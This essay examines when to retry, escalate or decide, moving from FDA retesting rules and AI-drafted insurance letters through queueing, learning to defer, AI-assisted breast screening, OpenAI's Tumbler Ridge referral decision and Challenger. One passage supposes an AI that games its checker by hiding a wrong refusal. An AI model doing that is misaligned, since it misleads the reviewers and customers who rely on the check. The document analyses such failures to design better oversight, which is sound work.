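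FDA inspectors had found companies that repeated a test until it passed and then ignored the failures. The agency calls this "testing into compliance" and objects to it because a laboratory that found no error in the first test has no scientific reason to believe the second one instead. Averaging the results doesn't solve the problem. In one of the FDA's examples, a first result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% average 90%, just high enough to pass, but the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they vary so much that they may not be reliable.

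A batch that fails a test isn't always rejected. The FDA describes a batch with a first result of 89.5% followed by seven retests between 98.8% and 99.1%. If the investigators find no problem in production and the batch's other test results are consistent with the retests, the quality unit may reasonably release the batch, even without finding the cause of the low first result.

Much of this approach comes from a 1993 court case in which the government sought an order against Barr Laboratories, a drug manufacturer that used to throw out failing results when a retest passed. The government argued that a single failing result meant the batch had failed unless the company could show that the result was invalid. Barr replied that a batch hadn't failed until further tests confirmed the result.

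In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc*, Judge Wolin (1993) accepted neither position. He called the government's approach "extreme", because one bad result from a million tablets would be enough to reject a batch. But he required a company to review the laboratory's work before retesting, and ruled that retesting couldn't continue "ad infinitum". He left the number of retests to scientific judgement, but said a company couldn't justify releasing a batch when only half or two-thirds of its tests passed. Results of 89%, 91% and 91%, for instance, called for more testing.

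The FDA then used parts of the ruling in its guide for inspecting quality control laboratories, according to *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms* in the trade publication Pink Sheet. The 2022 guidance repeats, almost word for word, Wolin's requirement that a company's procedure include a point at which testing ends. Pink Sheet also reported that Barr had a year to complete studies showing that its processes worked.

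### Regenerating a draft until it passes

AI makes a similar shortcut very easy. If a draft fails a check, software can order another one, and keep going until one passes.

Redrafting a rejected letter and checking it again differs slightly from testing into compliance, because each draft is a new item. An insurer may discard a bad letter and write another, just as a drug company may scrap a bad batch and make another. Repeating the check on the same letter is closer to testing into compliance. If the check is an AI model that sometimes gives different results for the same letter, an insurer could repeat it until the letter passes.

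New drafts have a different problem, which is that the check is imperfect and every bad draft is another chance for it to make a mistake. Suppose that it passes a bad draft with probability *b*. It catches one bad draft with probability 1 − *b*, and it catches *k* independent bad drafts with probability (1 − *b*)^*k*. The probability that at least one gets through is therefore:

1 − (1 − *b*)^*k*

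If the check misses 10% of bad drafts and the AI produces five bad drafts, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With the 20% miss rate assumed earlier for the insurer's check, it is 67%.

The formula assumes that every draft is bad. That would be true of the homeowner's letter if the AI never received the add-on, because it would refuse to pay for the floor every time. For most letters, though, a second draft has a good chance of being right. Suppose there are 1,000 letters. For 900 of them, the AI has the information it needs and gets 95% of drafts right. For the other 100, the add-on is missing and every draft is wrong. The check misses 10% of bad drafts and raises no false alarms. Each letter goes out as soon as a draft passes.

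| Try | Good letters that pass | Bad letters that pass | Share of passing letters that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 855 | 15 | 2% |
| 2 | 38 | 9 | 19% |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 82% |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 99% |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | nearly 100% |

The first retry is useful because it produces 38 good letters and only 9 bad ones. The third, fourth and fifth tries together add about 2 good letters and 22 bad ones. By then almost all the letters the AI can get right have already gone out, so a letter that finally passes on the fifth try is almost certainly wrong.

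Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar pattern in programming tasks. They generated 200 solutions per task with each language model, took the first one that passed a limited set of tests, and checked it with a much more thorough set. A working solution earned one point. A faulty solution that had passed the limited tests lost between zero and eight points, depending on how harmful they assumed it to be.

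Even with free computing, the best number of tries was often below ten. When a faulty solution did more harm than a working one did good, the best number of tries for a weak model could be zero. Tasks that needed more tries tended to be harder, and so were more likely to produce a faulty solution that passed the check.

These models are old, and much of the difference between weak and strong models came from tasks with poor tests. A better model would get more drafts right the first time, so the numbers would change. But generating more drafts doesn't make the check better at detecting bad ones.

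The 41% figure also depends on the drafts being independent, and drafts from the same AI and the same file often share a fault. In the extreme case, the check either always misses that fault or always catches it, and the probability stays at 10% however many drafts the AI produces. Real cases probably fall in between. For example, if the check catches every bad draft for half of the letters and misses 20% of bad drafts for the other half, it still misses 10% overall, but the probability after five tries is 34%. The lower figure isn't a reason to keep trying, since the next draft will probably have the same fault.

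The chance that a bad draft gets through can also be higher than 41% if the AI adjusts its drafts to the check. Suppose the software tells the AI that its letter cites an exclusion that an add-on changes. The AI might correct the refusal, or it might keep it and stop citing the exclusion. If a bad draft's chance of passing rises from 10% on the first try to 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on the next four, the chance that one gets through is 85%.

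The insurer could borrow several of the FDA's rules. Before ordering a new draft, the reviewer or the software should look for the cause of the failure, since supplying a missing add-on will help more than another four tries. The insurer should set a limit on tries in advance. In the example above, two would be sensible, and any letter that fails twice would go to the reviewer. The reviewer should also get the failed drafts, because a letter that passed on the second try deserves a closer look than one that passed on the first, and the two may look equally good on the screen.

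A second check can do the job of the second analyst. If it also misses 10% of bad drafts, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, a bad draft gets past both 1% of the time. After five bad drafts, the probability that at least one has got through is about 5% instead of 41%. Two checks that use the same AI model would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

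## When escalating costs less than deciding: thresholds and queues

A letter that has failed its check twice goes to the reviewer, who can settle the matter or pass it to the claims specialist. Escalating takes the specialist's time, while settling it risks a mistake. To compare the two, the insurer needs to estimate roughly how much each kind of mistake costs and how likely the letter is to be bad.

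### The cheapest outcome for one letter

Let *p* be the probability that the letter is bad, *M* the cost of sending a bad letter, *F* the cost of rejecting a good one, and *e* the cost of escalating. Sending the letter costs *M* if it is bad and nothing if it is good, an average of *pM*. Rejecting it costs *F* if it was good, an average of (1 − *p*)*F*. Escalating costs *e* either way, assuming for now that the specialist is always right. So escalating is the cheapest choice when *e* is less than both *pM* and (1 − *p*)*F*, or in other words when:

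*e*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *e*/*F*

This is a version of a rule from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which concerned pattern-recognition machines that could decline to classify a pattern. Declining is usually called the "reject option", but here it corresponds to escalating a letter, not rejecting it. In the simplest form of the rule, both kinds of mistake cost the same. If a mistake costs 1 and declining costs 0.2, the machine should classify a pattern only when its classification has more than an 80% chance of being correct. Hu's *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives the version with unequal costs, which has the two limits above.

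Suppose sending a bad letter costs the insurer and its customer $1,000 on average, rejecting a good one costs $50 in delay and extra work, and asking the specialist costs $10. The limits are then 10/1,000 and 1 − 10/50, so the reviewer should escalate any letter whose chance of being bad is between 1% and 80%.

| Chance that the letter is bad | Send | Reject | Escalate | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
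| 0.5% | $5 | $49.75 | $10 | Send |
| 5% | $50 | $47.50 | $10 | Escalate |
| 30% | $300 | $35 | $10 | Escalate |
| 90% | $900 | $5 | $10 | Reject |

Without a specialist, the reviewer would send letters with less than a 4.8% chance of being bad and reject the rest. At 4.8%, either choice costs about $48 on average, so it is never worth paying more than that to escalate. Hu gives this ceiling as *MF*/(*M* + *F*). Escalation therefore saves the most on letters that are probably fine. At 50%, the reviewer is much less certain, but rejecting the letter costs only $25 on average.

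The limits also vary from letter to letter. If sending the homeowner's wrong refusal would have cost $6,000, the lower limit for that letter was about 0.2%. The upper limit stays the same because it doesn't depend on *M*.

Specialists make mistakes too. Suppose this one sends one bad letter in 200 and rejects one good letter in 50. The average cost of escalating becomes 10 + 5*p* + (1 − *p*), which is between $11 and $15, and the range for escalation shrinks to between 1.1% and 72%. If the specialist sent one bad letter in 20, the top of the range would fall to 39%, because rejecting a letter that is probably bad costs little on average, while escalating it risks the specialist sending it.

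The reviewer may also be able to fix the letter. Suppose a fix takes $6 worth of time and leaves 1% of letters bad. The total is $6 plus 1% of $1,000, or $16, so asking the more careful specialist is cheaper. If the fix leaves only 0.2% of letters bad, the total is $8, and fixing the letter is cheaper than escalating it. The insurer would need a lot of data to tell these two cases apart. If 1% of fixed letters are bad, a sample of 100 contains no bad ones 37% of the time. The comparison applies only to fixes the reviewer has the authority to make, which excludes deciding what a policy covers.

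### The specialist's queue

So far, escalating a letter has cost $10 however many the reviewer escalates, which leads to absurd results. On the figures assumed earlier, 20 of the 1,900 letters that the software doesn't flag each day are bad. That is 1.05%, just above the 1% limit, so the insurer should apparently escalate all 1,900 to save an average of about 53 cents on each. The specialist would then receive nearly 240 letters an hour over an eight-hour day.

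Suppose one specialist can clear 12 cases an hour, taking five minutes a case instead of the 15 assumed earlier because many of the cases are now easy. If cases arrive at random, and most are quick but a few take much longer, the mean time from arrival to decision is 1/(12 − *a*) hours, where *a* is the average number arriving per hour. Each case also delays the ones behind it, so adding a case increases the total delay by more than its own wait.

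| Cases arriving per hour | Mean time to a decision | Total delay from one more case |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
| 11.5 | 2 hours | 48 hours |
| 12 | No limit | No limit |

A queue forms even when the specialist has time to spare, because idle time at nine o'clock can't be used for five cases that arrive together at ten. At 11.5 cases an hour, the work still fits within the reviewer's time, which is Naito's condition for real review, yet the average case takes two hours in the long run, including the wait. The queue can take weeks to reach its average length at that rate, so a short pilot would make the arrangement look better than it is.

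If each hour of delay costs $1 per letter and ten letters arrive an hour, escalating one more costs $10 plus $3 for three hours of delay, or $13. The reviewer should then escalate at probabilities between 1.3% and 74%. At 11.5 arrivals an hour, escalating one more letter costs $58, which is above the $48 ceiling, so no letter is worth escalating.

As escalating gets more expensive, the reviewer should mostly reject more letters rather than send more. If escalating costs $40, for example, the range for escalation is 4% to 20%. The lower limit has risen by only three percentage points, while the upper limit has fallen by 60, because wrongly rejecting a letter costs the insurer much less than wrongly sending one. The reviewer therefore shouldn't send doubtful letters just because the specialist is busy.

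A threshold that works at ten cases an hour can stop working even if no one changes it. If the AI gets worse and escalates 12.5 cases an hour at the same threshold, the specialist's backlog grows by about four cases a day and reaches about 80 after 20 working days.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) proves that, in its model, the threshold for escalating should rise as the backlog grows and fall as the AI becomes less reliable. Both happen at once when an AI starts to fail, because more cases need a person and the people are already busy. Beyond a certain load, no threshold can keep both the errors and the queue under control. But the model only allows a case to be automated or escalated. The insurer can also reject a letter, which costs $50 if the letter was good but doesn't release a bad one or lengthen the specialist's queue.

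Loosening the threshold to suit the number of staff means accepting more errors. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) proposes a system that raises the AI's permitted error rate when people can't keep up with the cases it passes on. The system still has a statistical guarantee, but only for the higher error rate.

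A queue can also be stable but too slow. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, treats escalation as ineffective if the average wait is longer than the time in which someone could still reverse the action. Its remedies are to add staff, escalate fewer cases, block that type of action, or refuse any action that nobody can review in time. More generally, it argues that choosing a sensible escalation threshold requires also deciding how many people will handle the cases.

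At 11.5 cases an hour, adding a second specialist to the same queue would cut the mean time from two hours to about six and a half minutes, though each specialist would be idle for slightly more than half the day. The relief is temporary if the workload keeps growing. Naito calculates that doubling reviewers' capacity postpones the overload by 2.6 years if their load grows by 30% a year.

Cases that come back also take up capacity. *Queue & AI* (2026) models rework as extra traffic that rejoins the same queue. In a model of this kind, with ten new cases an hour, the mean time rises from 30 minutes to 75 if one case in ten returns to the specialist. If one in six returns, the backlog grows without limit.

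### Letting software choose what to escalate

When an AI system handles millions of cases, reviewers can't estimate *p* for each one, so the software has to do it. The usual method is to measure how confident the AI is in each case and send the cases below some threshold to a reviewer.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested this on AI judges, which are language models that compare two texts and pick the better one. A cheap model judged each pair first. If its confidence was too low, the pair went to a stronger model. If no model was confident enough, the system gave no verdict.

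The models overestimated how often people would agree with them, whether Jung and colleagues asked a model how sure it was or read the probability directly from its output. The researchers got better estimates by prompting the model several times, each time with example judgements from a different person, and averaging the results. For GPT-4, this halved the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

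The researchers set the threshold using about 500 pairs that people had already judged. They started with a very strict threshold and lowered it step by step, stopping before the rate of disagreement with people could plausibly exceed a chosen limit, after allowing for luck in a small sample. If the limit is 10%, the method is mathematically guaranteed to have a high probability (90% in their tests) of finding a threshold at which the AI agrees with people on at least 90% of the cases it decides.

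In a test on summaries with that 10% limit, the system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs, each with a different random split of the data, and decided 55.7% of the cases. Simply letting GPT-4 decide whenever its confidence was at least 90% covered 89.6% of the cases but met the target in only 42% of runs. In a test on chatbot answers with an 85% target, this shortcut met the target in 0.1% of runs, compared with 91% for the full method.

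The guarantee leaves people with many cases to decide. Out of 1,000 pairs of summaries, the AI would decide about 557 without review and could disagree with people on about 56 of them. People would have to decide the other 443, which would also be harder than average. When several people judged each pair of chatbot answers, an average of 90% agreed with the majority on the pairs the AI had decided, but only 82% on the pairs it had declined. An insurer that measured its specialist's error rate on ordinary letters would therefore probably underestimate the rate on escalated ones.

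The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When Jung and colleagues set the threshold on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another, it still met the target in more than 90% of runs. This is reassuring, but both groups were answering the same sort of question. The judges were also much weaker than today's models, which would probably decide more cases at the same target.

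A further difficulty is that a system already in use gets feedback only on the cases it escalates. Suppose answers at a certain confidence level are correct 85% of the time. There is about a 20% chance that the first ten are all correct. If the system then stopped escalating such answers, it would never get the evidence that those ten results were lucky.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an algorithm that deliberately underestimates the AI's accuracy until it has enough expert verdicts. In a run of 50,000 queries, it would estimate the accuracy at only 27% after ten right answers out of ten, and at 88% after 100 out of 100. With the insurer's costs, and ignoring the queue, the specialist would have to confirm about 1,300 letters in a row before the algorithm stopped sending similar ones for review.

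Their work belongs to a field called *learning to defer*, which studies when an AI should decide and when it should defer to an expert. Wang and Rachev criticise the field's early work for treating an expert's time as a fixed cost. Saketos and colleagues instead include in the cost of each escalation the delay it will cause. They tested the algorithm on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. On the medical questions, accounting for the queue was essential when the experts were slow, but made no difference when they always answered before the next question arrived.

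Two of their assumptions would be risky for an insurer: that the experts are always right, and that when the queue is full, the AI's answer goes out however doubtful it is. Under *SARC*, the system would refuse the action instead.

### One radiologist or two

The best evidence from practice comes from breast screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. This finds more cancers than a single reading but takes a lot of time, and many countries are short of radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to a control group, where two radiologists read every examination without AI, or to a group where an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination.

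Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more they could turn on marks highlighting suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. The AI never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. In either group, a radiologist who was unsure could refer the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists reviewed it and decided together whether to recall the woman for more tests.

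*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.2% of the examinations in the AI group scored 10. Radiologists did 61,248 readings in that group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and recalled almost the same number of women who turned out not to have cancer (772 with AI and 765 without).

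Radiologists referred 3.8% of examinations to consensus meetings in the AI group and 3.7% in the control group. The researchers had worried that radiologists reading alone would be anxious and refer more cases, which would have moved some of the work from one queue to another.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted *interval cancers*, which screening had missed or which had developed since. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The results were consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI group passed, but the trial didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with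 AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

The second readings went to the examinations most likely to show cancer. In Lång and colleagues' early analysis of the first 80,000 women, radiologists found cancer in about one in 14 examinations that scored 10, but only one in 5,000 that scored 1 to 7.

The cost rule also has an upper limit, above which rejecting an item costs less than asking anyone. In screening, this would mean recalling the woman automatically. The trial's radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the early analysis, they recalled only 189 of these 490 women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Automatic recall would have sent another 301 women for tests, increasing the AI group's total recalls by 35%, so asking a radiologist was worthwhile even at the highest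 scores.

The scores and marks may also have helped radiologists find cancers, so we can't tell how much of the extra detection came from the choice between one reader and two. But that choice clearly reduced the number of readings. All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists, so the results may differ elsewhere.

### Confident mistakes

The main objection to all these methods is that the cost rule works only if *p* is about right. The estimates need to be *calibrated*, which means that about 1% of the letters with an estimated 1% chance of being bad are in fact bad. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best results when the estimates contain errors.

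The estimates don't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that they only have to put the probability on the correct side of a threshold. If the insurer's AI confuses 30% with 50%, no harm is done, because the reviewer should escalate both. But suppose that 1,000 letters each have a 5% chance of being bad and the AI estimates 0.5%. The insurer sends them all, and the 50 bad ones cost $50,000. Escalating all 1,000 would have cost $10,000, not counting the effect on the queue. Because the specialist never sees these letters, they can't warn anyone that the estimates are wrong.

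Breast screening has a similar problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares the version of the AI used in the Swedish trial with a newer one. The newer version gave a score of 10 to more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but not to more of the interval cancers (about 45% with both versions). Under the trial's rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader. A second reader wouldn't have caught all of these cancers, since many aren't visible at the time of screening. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

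One partial remedy is to escalate when two independent judgements disagree, even if both are confident. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. A cancer that both radiologists miss can still be caught this way, unless the AI misses it too.

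Calibration can also fail when a system moves to a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluates Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers first tested it on 115,973 past mammograms, then ran it at 12 sites without affecting patients' care. The live cases differed enough from the past ones that the threshold needed recalibrating, which the researchers discovered before any patient depended on it.

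Good calibration on average can also hide a group of cases where the AI is usually wrong. Suppose 95% of the letters an AI decides concern standard policies and 5% concern policies with add-ons. If it gets 5% of the standard letters wrong and 60% of the add-on letters wrong, its overall error rate is still under 8%, within a 10% limit.

The homeowner's letter would have been in the second group. An AI that never received the add-on would have had no basis for low confidence in the refusal, so a confidence threshold would have let the letter through. A separate check against the customer's file caught it. The insurer can add escalation rules that don't depend on confidence, such as escalating every refusal on a policy with an add-on, provided that it words them clearly and reviewers follow them. At $10 a letter, escalating those refusals is worth doing if more than 1% of them are wrong and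 the specialist has time.

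## How the criteria for escalation are worded and read

A reviewer can follow the rule "escalate every refusal on a policy with an add-on" just by looking at the file. Rules that rely on words such as "significant" or "credible" are harder to follow.

If the insurer tells reviewers to escalate "significant" disputes, the wording is ambiguous, because one reviewer may go by the amount and another by how hard the policy is to interpret. A rule to escalate refusals of more than $10,000 is clear, but its threshold is too high. Reviewers will all read it the same way and send the homeowner's $6,000 refusal without escalating it.

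A subtler fault is leaving unclear what reviewers should do when evidence is missing. Suppose an insurer's rule is to escalate a refusal letter "if it is wrong about cover", and the file mentions an add-on but doesn't contain its terms. One reviewer sends the letter because nothing shows that the refusal is wrong, while another escalates it because nothing shows that the refusal is right. The insurer hasn't specified the *burden of proof*, which is who has to produce evidence to get their way.

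Different faults in a rule need different fixes. Defining "significant" more carefully won't help if the threshold is too high, and lowering the threshold won't help a reviewer decide what to do about a missing document.

### The ChatGPT account that OpenAI didn't report

In June 2025 a Canadian teenager, Jesse Van Rootselaar, described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged the posts, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some saw the posts as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account without telling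 anyone outside the company.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers had considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for referral.

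O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to attack someone without discussing the target, means and timing in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police.

The new criteria seem to predate the shooting, since O'Leary wrote that OpenAI began refining them with outside experts "several months ago". If so, OpenAI had decided the old criteria were too rigid before it knew what this user would do, and it could have applied the new ones to accounts it had recently banned for violence. O'Leary doesn't say whether anyone tried. An organisation that loosens a criterion should reread at least the serious cases that fell just short of the old one.

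OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. Survivors, victims' families and the province are suing. *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a complaint alleging that OpenAI's investigations team recommended a referral and that the company rejected it twice. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims that the company's global affairs team blocked the referral. OpenAI denies that it was protecting its image or valuation and says Altman was not involved.

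No court has ruled on these allegations, and a hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss is scheduled for 11 February 2027. But on 3 December a judge ordered the release of most of the chat logs, so outsiders will be able to read much of what the reviewers read (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

No law set OpenAI's criterion for escalation. Canada did not require AI companies to report threats (The Next Web, *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police*, April 2026). A Canadian bill would make chatbot providers liable for harms (McLauchlan, *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide*, June 2026). OpenAI argues that it does not have the duty psychotherapists have to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026).

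### Why OpenAI might want a high threshold

The reviewers in June 2025 had a set of violent posts and didn't know whether the author would act on them. The posts will look more alarming to us because we know the outcome. People also write about violence because they are frightened, angry, researching something or working on a novel, and very few of them go on to shoot anyone.

Suppose that in a year, reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent posts as worrying as these, and that five of the owners will attack someone. A strict criterion picks out one of the five, plus 10 harmless people. A looser one picks out four of the five, plus 200 harmless people. Loosening the criterion gives the police a chance to stop three more attacks, but it also means they visit 190 more people who would never have hurt anyone.

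The visit might be more than a polite conversation, which would make that trade harder for many people to accept. OpenAI has cited a case in Brazil as evidence that its referrals work. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the man involved, a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers, spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The published facts don't establish whether the police prevented a murder or locked up an innocent man. OpenAI hasn't said how many of its more than 200 referrals concerned real threats.

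Referring a user to the police intrudes on their privacy even when the police do nothing. OpenAI says that ChatGPT urged Van Rootselaar to seek professional help more than 500 times. People who need that advice may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to lead to a call to the police. A referral also might not have prevented the shooting. The Next Web, which is scathing about OpenAI, accepts that nobody can know whether the police would have acted.

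These are good arguments against calling the police too readily, but they have much less force against asking a colleague. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes several stages before a referral. A trained reviewer can dismiss a flag or pass it on for closer review, and a small number of cases go to an in-depth investigation that uses structured criteria. A mistaken escalation at these stages takes up staff time and reduces the user's privacy somewhat, so the threshold can be much lower than the one for calling the police. In June 2025 the case reached senior managers but did not pass the last threshold.

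### Which fault it was

OpenAI's own account suggests that the threshold was too high, because the company changed its criteria and says the new criteria would have reversed the decision.

But the wording was probably ambiguous as well. O'Leary wrote about imminent *planning*, while a spokeswoman quoted by The Decoder described the threshold as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Someone can be a serious risk without revealing a plan, so an employee looking for a risk and one looking for a plan could both read the posts accurately and still disagree. According to The Next Web, the employees who wanted to contact the police saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", which is very close to the spokeswoman's wording.

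The current public wording is almost the same. In April, OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI has changed what evidence it will accept, but a reader could not tell from the two phrases that it would ban Van Rootselaar under the earlier one and report her under the current one.

In June 2025, the OpenAI employees who wanted a referral apparently bore the burden of proof and had to find signs of a plan. They couldn't, so OpenAI didn't refer the account. The reviewers could see only what the user had typed, so OpenAI was in effect asking them for evidence they had no means of getting. The police could have asked whether she had a gun.

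In Gizmodo's summary of OpenAI's earlier policy, reviewers "can" report an imminent threat to the police. The April version instead uses "we notify". Under "can", a manager may agree that a case meets the criterion and still not report it.

I think the evidence best fits a threshold that was too high because it required signs of a plan. I would read it differently if the lawsuits' allegations turned out to be true, since managers who reject a referral to protect the company's reputation would probably do so under a better rule too.

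### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals called O-rings stopped hot gas from escaping through the joints between the boosters' segments, and the engineers feared that cold would make the rubber too stiff to seal. On the coldest previous launch, with the seals at 53°F, more soot had got past them than ever before. The forecast implied a seal temperature of about 29°F. The engineers recommended waiting until the seals were at 53°F or warmer.

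Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, replied that the data didn't show a link with temperature, since gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to recommend the launch, without asking the engineers to vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

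Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident that the burden of proof had been reversed. Engineers normally had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly, but that night, he said, they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it wasn't. Under that standard, the lack of flight data for 29°F was a reason to go ahead rather than a reason to wait.

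Thiokol's engineers could have made a stronger case with the data they had. The commission found heat damage to the seals on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35/10,626, or about 0.3%. Thiokol's charts that evening didn't compare the damaged flights with the undamaged ones, though even that comparison would not have proved that the seals would fail at 29°F.

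NASA also had a written temperature limit, but people disagreed about what it meant. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, understood that the boosters were qualified only for temperatures from 40°F to 90°F. McDonald testified that Mulloy said the 40°F referred to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this was ridiculous, because such a huge mass of propellant would stay warm through hours of extreme cold while the seals froze. A numerical criterion is clear only if it also specifies what to measure.

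### How damaged seals became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explains in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) why NASA was still flying with these seals. The designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage them. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it eroded one by 0.053 inches, about a fifth of its thickness. Engineers found in tests that a seal would still work with nearly twice as much erosion, and they judged the risk acceptable.

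Later flights had more erosion, and on some of them gas got past the first seal towards the backup behind it. Each time, engineers studied the damage, found reasons to think the joint would hold, and formally accepted the risk. The next review started from the new level of damage. Vaughan named this the *normalisation of deviance*.

NASA's acceptance of some seal damage as normal helps explain why the burden of proof fell on the engineers who wanted to stop flying. They were now the ones proposing a change, and managers expected them to justify it. Mulloy complained on the call that Thiokol was trying to invent a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch.

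Vaughan concluded that the managers were largely following NASA's usual procedures and did not knowingly risk the crew's lives. This is the most disputed part of the book. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan had attributed to culture what was really managers exercising power over engineers. The presidential commission had also been harsher, finding that Thiokol's management changed its position, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

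Vaughan's account works well for the years before the launch, when some of the engineers who later objected had themselves accepted damaged seals. It works less well for the last half hour, because gradual drift doesn't explain why the managers stopped discussing the launch with Boisjoly and a colleague, who were still arguing against it, and voted without them.

An insurer can drift in the same way. If a specialist approves one letter with a missing document because the case seems simple, reviewers may treat that approval as the rule and judge the next exception against it. The insurer should keep the original limit and the reason for it in writing, and compare each new exception with that limit instead of with the last exception.

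### Giving two reviewers the same 100 letters

To find out whether a criterion is ambiguous before it causes harm, the insurer can ask two reviewers to decide separately which of 100 flagged letters they would escalate. Suppose each escalates 20, and they make the same decision on 80 letters.

| | Reviewer B escalates | Reviewer B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A escalates** | 10 | 10 |
| **Reviewer A doesn't** | 10 | 70 |

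The reviewers' 80% agreement is weaker than it sounds, because most of it comes from letters that neither would escalate. If each had picked 20 of the 100 letters at random, they would on average have both escalated 4% of the letters (0.2 × 0.2) and both passed over 64% (0.8 × 0.8), for a total agreement of 68%.

A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

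κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.375 is weak. If reviewer A escalates a customer's letter, there is only a 50% chance that reviewer B would have escalated it too, so whether the specialist sees the letter depends heavily on who is working that day.

The result is also imprecise because it rests on only 100 letters. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.62, and halving the width would take about 400 letters.

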